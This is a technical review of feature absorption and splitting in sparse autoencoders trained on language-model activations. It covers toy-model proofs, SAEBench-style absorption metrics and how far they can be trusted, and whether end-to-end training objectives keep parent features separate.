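# Do downstream-aware training objectives resolve feature absorption and parent–child splitting in sparse dictionaries?

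## What are feature splitting and absorption, and why does ordinary training produce them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, is one hidden unit of the autoencoder and ideally tracks one recognisable property of the text, such as "this word starts with S".

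In feature absorption, a latent seems to track a property such as "starts with S" but stays off on certain S-words, where a latent for something more specific supplies the missing information. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. They also argued that the training objective causes it, because when one property implies another, the usual objective gives a better score to an autoencoder with absorption than to one without it. If they are right, more data or more careful tuning will not fix absorption, but a different objective might.

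### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The entries in this vector, the neurons, rarely mean one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. If so, an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the terms of that sum.

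The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activation vector *a* and computes how strongly each latent fires:

z = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each row of W_enc is one latent's encoder direction, which decides when that latent fires. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

â = W_dec · z + b_dec

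Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly the latent fires. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, and absorption depends on this difference. There are usually far more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

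loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latent activations, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty is meant to keep most latents off on any given input, because an explanation in terms of a few active latents is easier to read than one in terms of thousands. Ideally, the penalty would limit L0, the number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an imperfect approximation of L0 and point out that it also shrinks every positive activation towards zero. Their alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

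The L1 penalty can be halved without changing the output, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a later recipe in which the lengths can vary, but the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that both losses have the same optima up to rescaling. The choice between them still affects the arithmetic of absorption, as explained below.

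An SAE of this kind is local, meaning that its loss compares one layer's activations with their reconstruction and has no term for how the language model later uses those activations.

### Splitting, absorption and the two decompositions

Many features come in pairs where one implies the other. The token "short" starts with S, and every labrador is a dog. The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. The parent is present whenever the child is, but it can also be present without the child.

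How a dictionary represents such a family depends on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 512 latents they found one. With 4,096 they found three: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 they found many more, and they called this pattern feature splitting.

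Splitting can be harmless. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for "starts with L" instead of one. One fires on tokens that start with uppercase L and the other on tokens that start with lowercase l. Together they cover the whole feature, and the boundary between them is easy to state. For some purposes the pair may be more useful than a single latent.

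Another Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that looks like a clean detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It does not fire on the token "short", but a latent specific to variants of that word does. To test whether this second latent supplies the first letter, Chanin and colleagues used a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers switched this latent off, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect when they had first removed the probe direction from it. So the model uses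 the S direction inside the "short" latent to spell the word.

Absorption is worse than the split between L and l because its gaps follow no rule a reader could guess. The main latent's strongest examples all start with S, so a reader can't tell from them that it fails to fire on "short". The same problem would apply to a latent meant to monitor for bias or deception.

A dictionary can thus represent a child input such as "short" in two ways. In the parent-plus-child decomposition, both latents fire and each writes only its own feature. In the merged decomposition, only the child's latent fires, and it writes the parent's direction as well as its own. Someone interpreting the dictionary would prefer the parent-plus-child decomposition, but both can reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the sparsity term determines which one training favors.

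### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They created four mutually orthogonal features, each a random unit vector in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with magnitude 1.0. Each training input was the sum of the features present. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million of these inputs.

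When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent fired for one feature and wrote that feature's direction.

They then made one change, allowing feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did while keeping its overall rate at 5%. This made feature 0 a parent and feature 1 its child. The latent for feature 0 still wrote feature 0's direction, but it now fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times but wrote the sum of both features' directions. The dictionary still recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent, as cleanly as before.

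The hierarchy was the only change to a set-up that had just succeeded. Noise, overlapping features and too small a dictionary cannot explain the failure, because none of them was present.

### Why the merged decomposition has the lower loss

The accompanying proof considers a family of SAEs with a single dial, δ, which runs from 0 to 1. Call the parent's direction f₁ and the child's f₂ (features 0 and 1 of the experiment). Both have length one and they are orthogonal, so f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1 and f₁·f₂ = 0. The two latents are as follows:

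- The parent latent has encoder f₁ − δf₂ and decoder f₁.
- The child latent has encoder f₂ and decoder f₂ + δf₁.

δ = 0 gives the parent-plus-child decomposition, and δ = 1 gives the merged one. In between, the child latent contributes a fraction δ of the parent's direction, and the −δf₂ term in the parent's encoder reduces the parent latent's activation by the same fraction whenever the child is present.

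If only the parent is present, the input is f₁. The parent latent fires at (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1, the child latent at f₂·f₁ = 0, and the output is f₁, which is correct. If both are present, the input is f₁ + f₂. The parent latent then fires at (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), and the two δ terms cancel to leave f₁ + f₂, which is again correct. Write p₁₀ for the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ for the probability of both:

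| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction error | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | p₁₁ | 1 − δ | 1 | 0 | 2 − δ |
| Neither | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the solutions. The expected L1 norm is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls steadily as δ rises. With the experiment's rates of p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, it is 0.30 for the parent-plus-child decomposition and 0.25 for the merged one, which is a sixth lower. Any positive λ gives the same ranking. Starting from the clean solution, every small step towards merging lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves in that direction.

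The child latent's decoder, f₂ + δf₁, gets longer as δ grows, reaching length √2 at δ = 1. Part of the reduction in penalty therefore comes from lengthening the decoder, the loophole that unit-length decoders close. Under either fix, the child latent's penalty on a child input is √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the two latents' combined penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum decreases throughout the range, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. The expected penalty of the merged decomposition becomes 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.27, which is still below 0.30, though the reduction is closer to a tenth than a sixth.

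An L1 penalty on unit directions measures the length of the route to a point, and going straight there is shorter than going along one axis and then the other. Dorrell argues that whenever two latents fire on an input, one latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. Dorrell concludes that, with an unlimited supply of latents, there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for each data point. Gao and colleagues similarly note that very wide autoencoders that use a single latent per input can reconstruct perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

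TopK has no L1 term, but it also rewards merging. Suppose k = 2 and an input contains the parent, the child and one unrelated feature. The parent-plus-child decomposition needs three latents but can use only two, so it omits one feature and has a squared error of 1. The merged decomposition needs only two latents and has no error. For δ between 0 and 1, the parent latent is the weakest of the three and is dropped, leaving an error of (1 − δ)², which again falls as δ increases. Merging helps only on inputs with more than k features, where it frees a latent for a feature that would otherwise be dropped.

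Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with BatchTopK, a variant that shares its slots across a batch of inputs. They used twelve orthogonal features. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15%. With k = 2 they saw a clear absorption pattern. (A caption in the paper gives k = 12, but only about 2.1 features are present in an average input, so twelve slots would hardly constrain anything.)

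### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, and real implications have exceptions. Both soften absorption without removing it.

In a further run with four features and an L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's magnitude vary around 1.0 while the child's stayed fixed. The SAE gave these activations:

| Parent magnitude | Child magnitude | Child latent | Parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
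| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 |

They called this partial absorption. When the child is present, the parent latent still fires, but weakly, and it turns off when the parent's magnitude is below some threshold. In the second and third rows, the parent latent's activation is the parent's magnitude minus 0.78, because the child latent writes a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplies the rest. In the last row, 0.78 slightly exceeds the parent's magnitude, so the parent latent stays off. The value of δ settles below 1 because the parent latent can add to the parent's direction but cannot subtract from it. If the child latent wrote the full amount, the output would overshoot on every input with a weaker parent. Even so, the total activation with both features at full strength is 1.49,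 much closer to the 1.41 of a complete merger than to the 2 of a clean separation.

The other complication is that a child feature sometimes occurs without its parent. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, feature 1 (the child) appeared with feature 0 (the parent) in 95% of the child's occurrences and alone in the other 5%. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, so the child latent had taken over about a third of the parent's direction.

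The family of SAEs from the proof gives a rough explanation. When the child appears alone, the child latent still adds δ of the absent parent to the reconstruction, which gives a squared error of δ². If such inputs have probability p₀₁, merging adds p₀₁δ² to the reconstruction error and removes λp₁₁δ from the sparsity penalty. The loss is lowest at δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁), or at 1 if that is smaller. For small δ, the reduction in the penalty always exceeds the added error, because δ² shrinks faster than δ. The amount of merging depends on λ and on p₁₁/p₀₁, the ratio of how often the child appears with its parent to how often it appears without it. That ratio is 19 in the 95% experiment. For two independent features at the original rates it is one third, which with a small λ makes the effect negligible and fits the clean recovery in the first experiment. The formula ignores decoder length and biases,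 so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Partial absorption is a milder problem than full absorption for anyone using the parent latent as a detector, because the latent still activates and a low enough threshold will detect it.

### How far the argument reaches

The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal and always have magnitude 1, that the child never occurs without its parent, that the SAE has no bias terms, and that the other latents reconstruct everything else perfectly. Its strongest restriction is that the weights stay within the δ family. The proof therefore shows that the merged arrangement beats the separate one within that family, but a different arrangement outside it could beat both. The toy experiments partly address this, since their weights were free and training still produced the merged pattern.

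Dorrell's theory removes most of these assumptions. It derives conditions that any optimal dictionary under the L1 loss must meet, without assuming how the data arose. One condition concerns how much one latent's activation varies over the inputs where another latent is off. "Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so it has no range on those inputs. Dorrell shows that such a pair cannot be stable unless the two directions are identical. Absorption restores stability because it turns the pair into mutually exclusive categories, "labrador" and "dog, but not a labrador". Absorption can therefore be seen as feature splitting in which one of the pieces is a leftover category.

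Dorrell also checked a real SAE, trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or 14 million pairs, no pair violated the condition on text like the training data. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs did, and these violations were mostly hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loanwords fires so widely on French text that it is active whenever a certain grammatical latent is. The condition can therefore fail in a real SAE, but on text like its training data this SAE had no strictly nested pair of latents. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it assumes an ideal encoder, which a single linear layer with a ReLU may not match.

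Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain absorption differently in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat SAEs and several related methods as one optimisation problem with different inputs and targets. They prove that if a dictionary can have one latent for a whole group of sub-concepts, it can also have a latent that misses one member of the group and a second latent for that member alone. They connect such patterns with points where training can get stuck. Their argument covers more methods than the other two but establishes less about each, since showing that training might stop at a solution does not show that the solution has lower loss. Their analysis also approximates the loss using inputs with one feature present at a time, whereas a parent–child input has two.

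The broad picture is fairly settled. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises the toy-model studies as finding that ordinary SAEs recover features in favourable conditions but fail through absorption and splitting when features form a hierarchy.

### Objectives that look downstream

Some proposed remedies change the sparsity term, for instance by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Others bring in what the local loss leaves out, namely the rest of the network, and these fall into three families:

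- **End-to-end SAEs** train on the language model's output, which should stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- **Transcoders** read the input of one component of the model and predict that component's output; *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them as sparse stand-ins for a model's MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.
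- **Attribution penalties** ask that only a few latents have a sizeable estimated effect on the model's loss, where the estimate for each latent is its activation times the gradient of that loss.

The original motivation for downstream-aware objectives was broader than absorption. SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and Gao and colleagues note that the part they miss may be what matters most for the model's behaviour. When they substituted the output of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its language-modelling loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Anthropic proposed attribution penalties on the view that a feature both represents the input and acts on the output, and should be sparse in both roles. Chanin and colleagues listed that proposal among the possible solutions to absorption. The hope is that if later layers use "starts with S" as a single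 unit, whatever the word, then an objective that accounts for those layers will favour a dictionary with a single latent for it.

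## How is absorption measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Testing whether an objective keeps the parent latent intact requires counting the inputs on which that latent should fire but doesn't. This is easy on synthetic data, because the researcher chose which features are present. For a real language model, nobody knows for certain which features are present, so the standard measurements use the first letter of a word, which is never in dispute.

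### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing a few solved examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Spelling gives a correct label for every alphabetic token in the vocabulary without human judgement. It also gives 26 parent features, each with many children, because every word implies its first letter. The model is good at the task, so its activations must contain this information, and its answer is a single token, which makes the effect of an intervention easy to measure.

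Because spelling alone doesn't show that the letter is present at a particular layer, the researchers trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads and adds to. They trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest. A latent's failure to activate counts against the SAE only on tokens where the probe identifies the letter correctly. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had first-letter latents that matched the probe's accuracy.

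### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues computed the absorption rate in four steps:

1. **Find the main latents.** Train a sparse linear classifier for the letter on the SAE's latents and keep the latent with the largest weight. Add the next latent if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and so on. For the split between uppercase L and lowercase l, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01, so this letter has two main latents.
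2. **Collect the false negatives.** These are tokens where the probe identifies the letter but every main latent is off. If a letter has more than 200, sample 200.
3. **Estimate the effect of switching off each latent.** The quantity of interest is the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. The researchers approximated the effect with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations.
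4. **Apply two thresholds.** The token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The thresholds came from looking at the data, but the results don't depend much on them. According to Chanin and colleagues, any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold up to 0.05, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 work about as well. In the "short" example, the absorbing latent's effect was above 6, and every other latent's was well below 0.5.

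Step 3 stops working around layer 18 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, where attention copies the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it to answer. After that, switching off a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. The researchers therefore reported only layers 0 to 17, though they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

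Even in the early layers, the rate probably understates absorption. A token counts only if every main latent is completely off, which excludes partial absorption, and if one absorbing latent dominates, which excludes tokens where two latents absorb the feature equally. These strict criteria suited a paper that aimed to establish that absorption exists. They are less suitable for comparing objectives, because an objective that only turned full absorption into partial absorption would appear to have eliminated absorption.

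### The SAEBench score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a public suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a projection. They find the main latents in much the same way, with the same 0.03 threshold. They then ask how much of the probe's direction each latent writes. If latent i has activation zᵢ and unit decoder direction dᵢ, and the probe's unit direction is p, the latent contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p). Write M for the total contribution of the main latents and A for the total from all other latents whose contribution is positive. The score for one token is

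absorption = A / (A + M)  if M < a · p,  and 0 otherwise

where a is the model's activation vector. The condition means that the main latents fall short of the amount of the letter direction actually present. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes one minus this average, so a higher published number means less absorption.

For example, in the partially absorbed input from the four-feature experiment, the parent and child both have magnitude 1, and a · p = 1 if the probe points exactly along the parent's direction. The parent latent fires at 0.22, so M = 0.22. The child latent fires at 1.27, and its unit decoder direction has a parent component of about 0.615, so A = 1.27 × 0.615 ≈ 0.78. M is below 1, and the score is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22) = 0.78. The original rate would not count this input as absorption, because the parent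 latent still fires. If 5 tokens in 100 had this score and the other 95 scored zero, the average would be 0.039 and SAEBench would publish 0.961.

The projection works at every layer and doesn't require the model to perform the task in a prompt. It also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most cases were partial, shared or both, so the original rate could leave out much of the absorption.

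Replacing the ablation test with the projection loses causal evidence, which is a drawback when studying downstream-aware objectives. The ablation test shows that the model's answer depends on what the absorbing latent writes, whereas the projection shows only that the latent writes along a direction that a probe can use. Later layers may not use that direction.

The default settings also make the score less specific than it looks. SAEBench has thresholds for an absorbing latent's cosine similarity, its share of the projection and the number of absorbing latents, but the published defaults (−1, 0 and the whole dictionary) disable all three. Any latent with a positive contribution therefore counts, and negative contributions from other latents don't offset it.

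Suppose a dictionary has no absorption, but L1 shrinkage reduces the main latent's contribution, M, from 1.00 to 0.95. Forty unrelated latents are also active, half contributing +0.01 along the probe direction and half −0.01. These contributions cancel in the reconstruction, but A is still 0.20, so the score is 0.20 / 1.15, or about 0.17. If M were 1.00, the score would be zero. These numbers are invented, and the size of this effect in real SAEs is unclear. Still, a small positive score is weak evidence of absorption on its own, and differences between closely matched dictionaries deserve more weight than absolute levels.

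### Scores on local SAEs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They worked mostly with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, but also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on Llama. The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity, showed no obvious pattern by layer, and varied widely between letters.

Karvonen and colleagues covered a broader range in SAEBench, training more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from about 20 to 1,000. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. It worsened with width for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The plain L1 design did worse than all the others. Absorption also worsened with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents.

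Both trends follow from the loss argument. A tighter limit on active latents makes merging more valuable, and a wider dictionary has more word-specific latents that can absorb the letter.

A comparison between two objectives is informative only at equal L0 and equal width. If a new objective produces an SAE with an L0 of 100 and the baseline has an L0 of 40, the new SAE should show less absorption even if its loss does nothing to protect parent features. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs across an L0 range of 20 to 200, with directly comparable baselines, and comparing the whole curves. Matching L0 takes some care because a sparsity penalty, unlike TopK, doesn't let the researcher set it exactly.

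Raising L0 to reduce absorption also has a drawback. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with high L0. A latent that fired on every word would never miss a word starting with S, but it would be useless as a detector. An absorption score should therefore come with the main latent's precision.

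Scores from different papers are even harder to compare because the papers filter letters differently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) averages only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter only if the latent's own F1 exceeds 0.4. The second filter could remove the letters where absorption has damaged the main latent most.

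Absorption results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on the tests that use labelled concepts, including absorption. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. Most published scores also cover only spelling hierarchies, such as "short" and "starts with S", and the results may not hold for other kinds, such as "pig" and "mammal". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the test to families of concepts.

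### What would the score mean for a transcoder?

The formula takes dot products of the probe with the model's activation, *a*, and with the decoder directions, so all three must be in the same space. They are for a local SAE, because it reconstructs its own input. Karvonen and colleagues train the probe on residual-stream activations and use those same activations for *a*. Their paper doesn't discuss transcoders.

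A transcoder's encoder takes the input of an MLP layer, and its decoder predicts the layer's output. In most language models the two vectors have the same dimension, so the SAEBench formula would return a score, but the score might mean very little. Suppose the residual stream has a projection of 10 onto the S probe, and the MLP writes almost nothing in that direction because the letter is already there. The transcoder's main latent might contribute 0.3 and its other latents 0.2. The main latent's contribution is far below 10, so the condition holds, and the score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which would look like severe absorption even though the layer barely writes the letter.

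One fix is to train a new probe on the MLP's output and use that output as *a*. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but the score then measures how the MLP writes the first letter. An MLP may read "starts with S" in order to write something else, in which case the output probe might find no first-letter information even if the encoder had a serious gap.

Another option is to keep the probe on the MLP's input and use it only to find false negatives, the tokens where the letter is present but the parent latent doesn't fire. This makes sense for a transcoder, because its encoder reads the MLP's input. It measures the parent latent's recall but doesn't show whether a child latent represents the letter on those tokens instead.

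Ablation could in principle supply the missing part, since it measures effects on the model's output and needs a shared space only for the cosine check. But information about the letter also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so switching off a transcoder latent may leave the answer unchanged even if that latent carries the letter. In a skip transcoder, the dense linear path can also write the letter direction, so the latents' shares cover only part of what the transcoder writes.

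End-to-end SAEs have a milder version of the problem. The formula applies to them because they read from and write to the same space. But they are trained to match the model's output, so their reconstructions may represent the letter along a somewhat different direction that later layers treat the same way. A probe trained on the original activations would then underestimate how much information about the letter the dictionary preserves.

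### Reliability

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, whereas the audit concerned measures of general quality. The audit therefore did not estimate how much the absorption score varies between random seeds or check the score against known features.

The results for two other tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, are still a reason for caution. Both tests switch off the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on a probe. SAEs scored lower on both as training went on, at least at some settings. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier singled out this test, together with absorption, for showing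 clear differences between SAE types, but such differences don't establish that a test measures the right thing.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. One of the tests, sparse probing with a single latent, closely resembles the step that picks the main latents for the absorption score. On this test, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy before a comparison of single runs is reliable. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 reduces this to about 0.004. The absorption score averages over at most 26 letters, and an unstable choice of main latent would change both A and M. The score seems likely to be noticeably noisy too, but no one has measured how noisy it is.

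Training seeds add further variation. Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements confidently distinguished the variants, and four of those seven concerned reconstruction. On several other measurements, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small advantage in absorption is therefore weak evidence when each objective was trained only once. The large gaps between SAE types are more credible.

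Synthetic data make a probe unnecessary because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. The benchmark matches each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and computes the latent's precision and recall in detecting that feature. Absorption should appear as low recall for parent latents on inputs where a child is present, but the headline scores average over all latents and don't isolate those cases. None of the designs the paper tested recovered the features perfectly.

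The benchmark cannot test downstream-aware objectives as it stands. Its activations come from a random generator with no network after them, so an end-to-end loss or an attribution penalty cannot be computed. Testing these objectives would require adding a downstream function and deciding whether it uses the parent as a unit, and that decision could determine the result.

### Comparing dictionaries without labels

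*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares two dictionaries without using letters or probes. It uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another while moving mass the shortest total distance. Each latent's mass is its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. Two latents are close if they fire on the same inputs with proportional strength, and far apart if they never fire together. The resulting plan shows how the mass of each latent in the first dictionary is distributed across the latents in the second.

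They work out this plan for splitting and for absorption. In their splitting model, several children with the same decoder direction divide the parent's inputs among them, and the plan divides the parent's mass among the children in proportion to the energy each takes over. In their absorption model, the first dictionary has separate parent and child latents, and the second has a leftover parent latent and a merged latent. If φ is the fraction of the parent's energy that occurs on child inputs, the plan sends 1 − φ of the parent's mass to the leftover latent and φ to the merged one. All of the child's mass goes to the merged latent.

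With the rates from the four-feature experiment, the parent has energy 0.25 and the child 0.05. The leftover latent has energy 0.20, and the merged latent has 0.10 because it fires at √2 on 5% of inputs. The plan moves 0.20 of the parent's energy to the leftover latent and the other 0.05 to the merged latent, so a fifth of the parent has been absorbed.

The same paper extends the L1 calculation to parents of any strength. If the parent is c times as strong as the child, merging lowers the penalty on a child input by (1 + c) − √(1 + c²) per unit of child activation. This reduction is about 0.59 for c = 1 (the drop from 2 to 1.41 found earlier) and about 0.76 for c = 2, so the incentive to merge grows with the parent's strength.

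The method has a serious practical limit as a measure of absorption. It needs a reference dictionary in which the parent is already separate, and nobody knows which dictionary that would be for a real model. The clean reading of φ also holds only when the four latents are isolated from the rest and the smoothing that the researchers normally add to the plan shrinks to zero. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same mass. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds and looked at how the differences between them changed with the topic of the test documents, but they didn't measure absorption.

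Matching latents by their effects on the model's output, instead of their firing patterns, can pair the wrong latents. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example. Suppose the parent is twice as strong as the child, and the two directions push a single output in opposite ways, +1 for the parent and −1 for the child per unit of activation. The merged latent then pushes the output up, because the parent's part outweighs the child's. It therefore has exactly the opposite effect from the child latent it replaced. The optimal transport plan sends as much of the child's mass as possible to the leftover parent latent, even though the two never fire on the same inputs, and the transported fraction no longer equals φ.

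## Do end-to-end objectives keep the parent feature separate?

An end-to-end SAE differs from a local one only in its training loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed two end-to-end losses because they thought reconstruction error was the wrong target. The size of an error in the activations is a poor guide to how much it changes the network's output, so a local SAE may devote latents to patterns in the data that the network hardly uses. They pointed to feature splitting as a sign of this.

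### The two losses

Each training step runs the language model twice on the same text, once as normal and once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations at layer l. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The loss then compares the next-token probabilities from the normal run, y, with those from the SAE run, ŷ. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart:

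loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with weight φ, and every decoder direction has length one. The loss doesn't compare the reconstruction with the original activation, so the SAE can output a very different vector as long as the final probabilities are right.

Braun and colleagues worried about that freedom. The SAE might exploit a transformation in some later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose, and so reach the right output by the wrong route. Their second loss therefore adds the reconstruction error at the later layers:

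loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · (z₁ + z₂ + …) + (β / (L − l)) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here a⁽ᵏ⁾ and â⁽ᵏ⁾ are the activations at layer k in the normal run and the SAE run, L is the number of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum starts at layer l + 1, so even this version does not penalize reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. "KL-only" and "KL-plus-downstream" refer to the two objectives.

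### Equal reconstructions give equal outputs

Braun and colleagues don't analyse a parent–child pair. The following new, unpublished calculation applies their losses to the two orthogonal features of the δ proof, the parent f₁ and the child f₂.

On a child input, the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent-plus-child decomposition reconstructs it with two latents that each fire at 1, one writing f₁ and the other f₂. The merged decomposition reconstructs it with a single latent that has the unit direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and fires at √2. When the parent occurs alone, the parent latent writes f₁ in both decompositions.

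The rest of the network receives only the reconstructed vector, which is the same under both decompositions. If a later neuron computes f₁ · â to read the parent's direction, the result is 1 in both cases. All later activations and output probabilities are also identical, however nonlinear the computation. The KL and downstream reconstruction terms are therefore equal, and only the L1 penalty differs. On a child input, it is 2 for parent-plus-child and about 1.41 for merged. At the rates of the four-feature experiment (the parent alone in 20% of inputs, both features in 5%), the expected penalties are 0.30 and 0.27, the same as for a local SAE with unit-length decoders, so both end-to-end losses favour the merged decomposition.

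End-to-end training would not necessarily keep the parent feature separate, even if every later layer used "starts with S" as a single unit. The merged latent already supplies the S direction in the right amount, so a separate parent latent would add to the penalty without improving the output.

The argument doesn't depend on exact reconstruction, which matters because end-to-end SAEs reconstruct activations rather poorly. Braun and colleagues measured the length of the reconstruction relative to the original at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, leaving out the first token position. The average ratio was 0.92 for a local SAE, 0.56 for KL-plus-downstream and 0.31 for KL-only. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each later component reads it, so the network can partly undo the shrinkage, and smaller activations reduce the L1 penalty. But a single latent can still point in the direction of the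 parent and child latents' sum and reproduce it with less total activation than the two need. If all activations shrink to a third, the saving from merging also shrinks to a third, but no other term in the loss favours keeping the latents separate.

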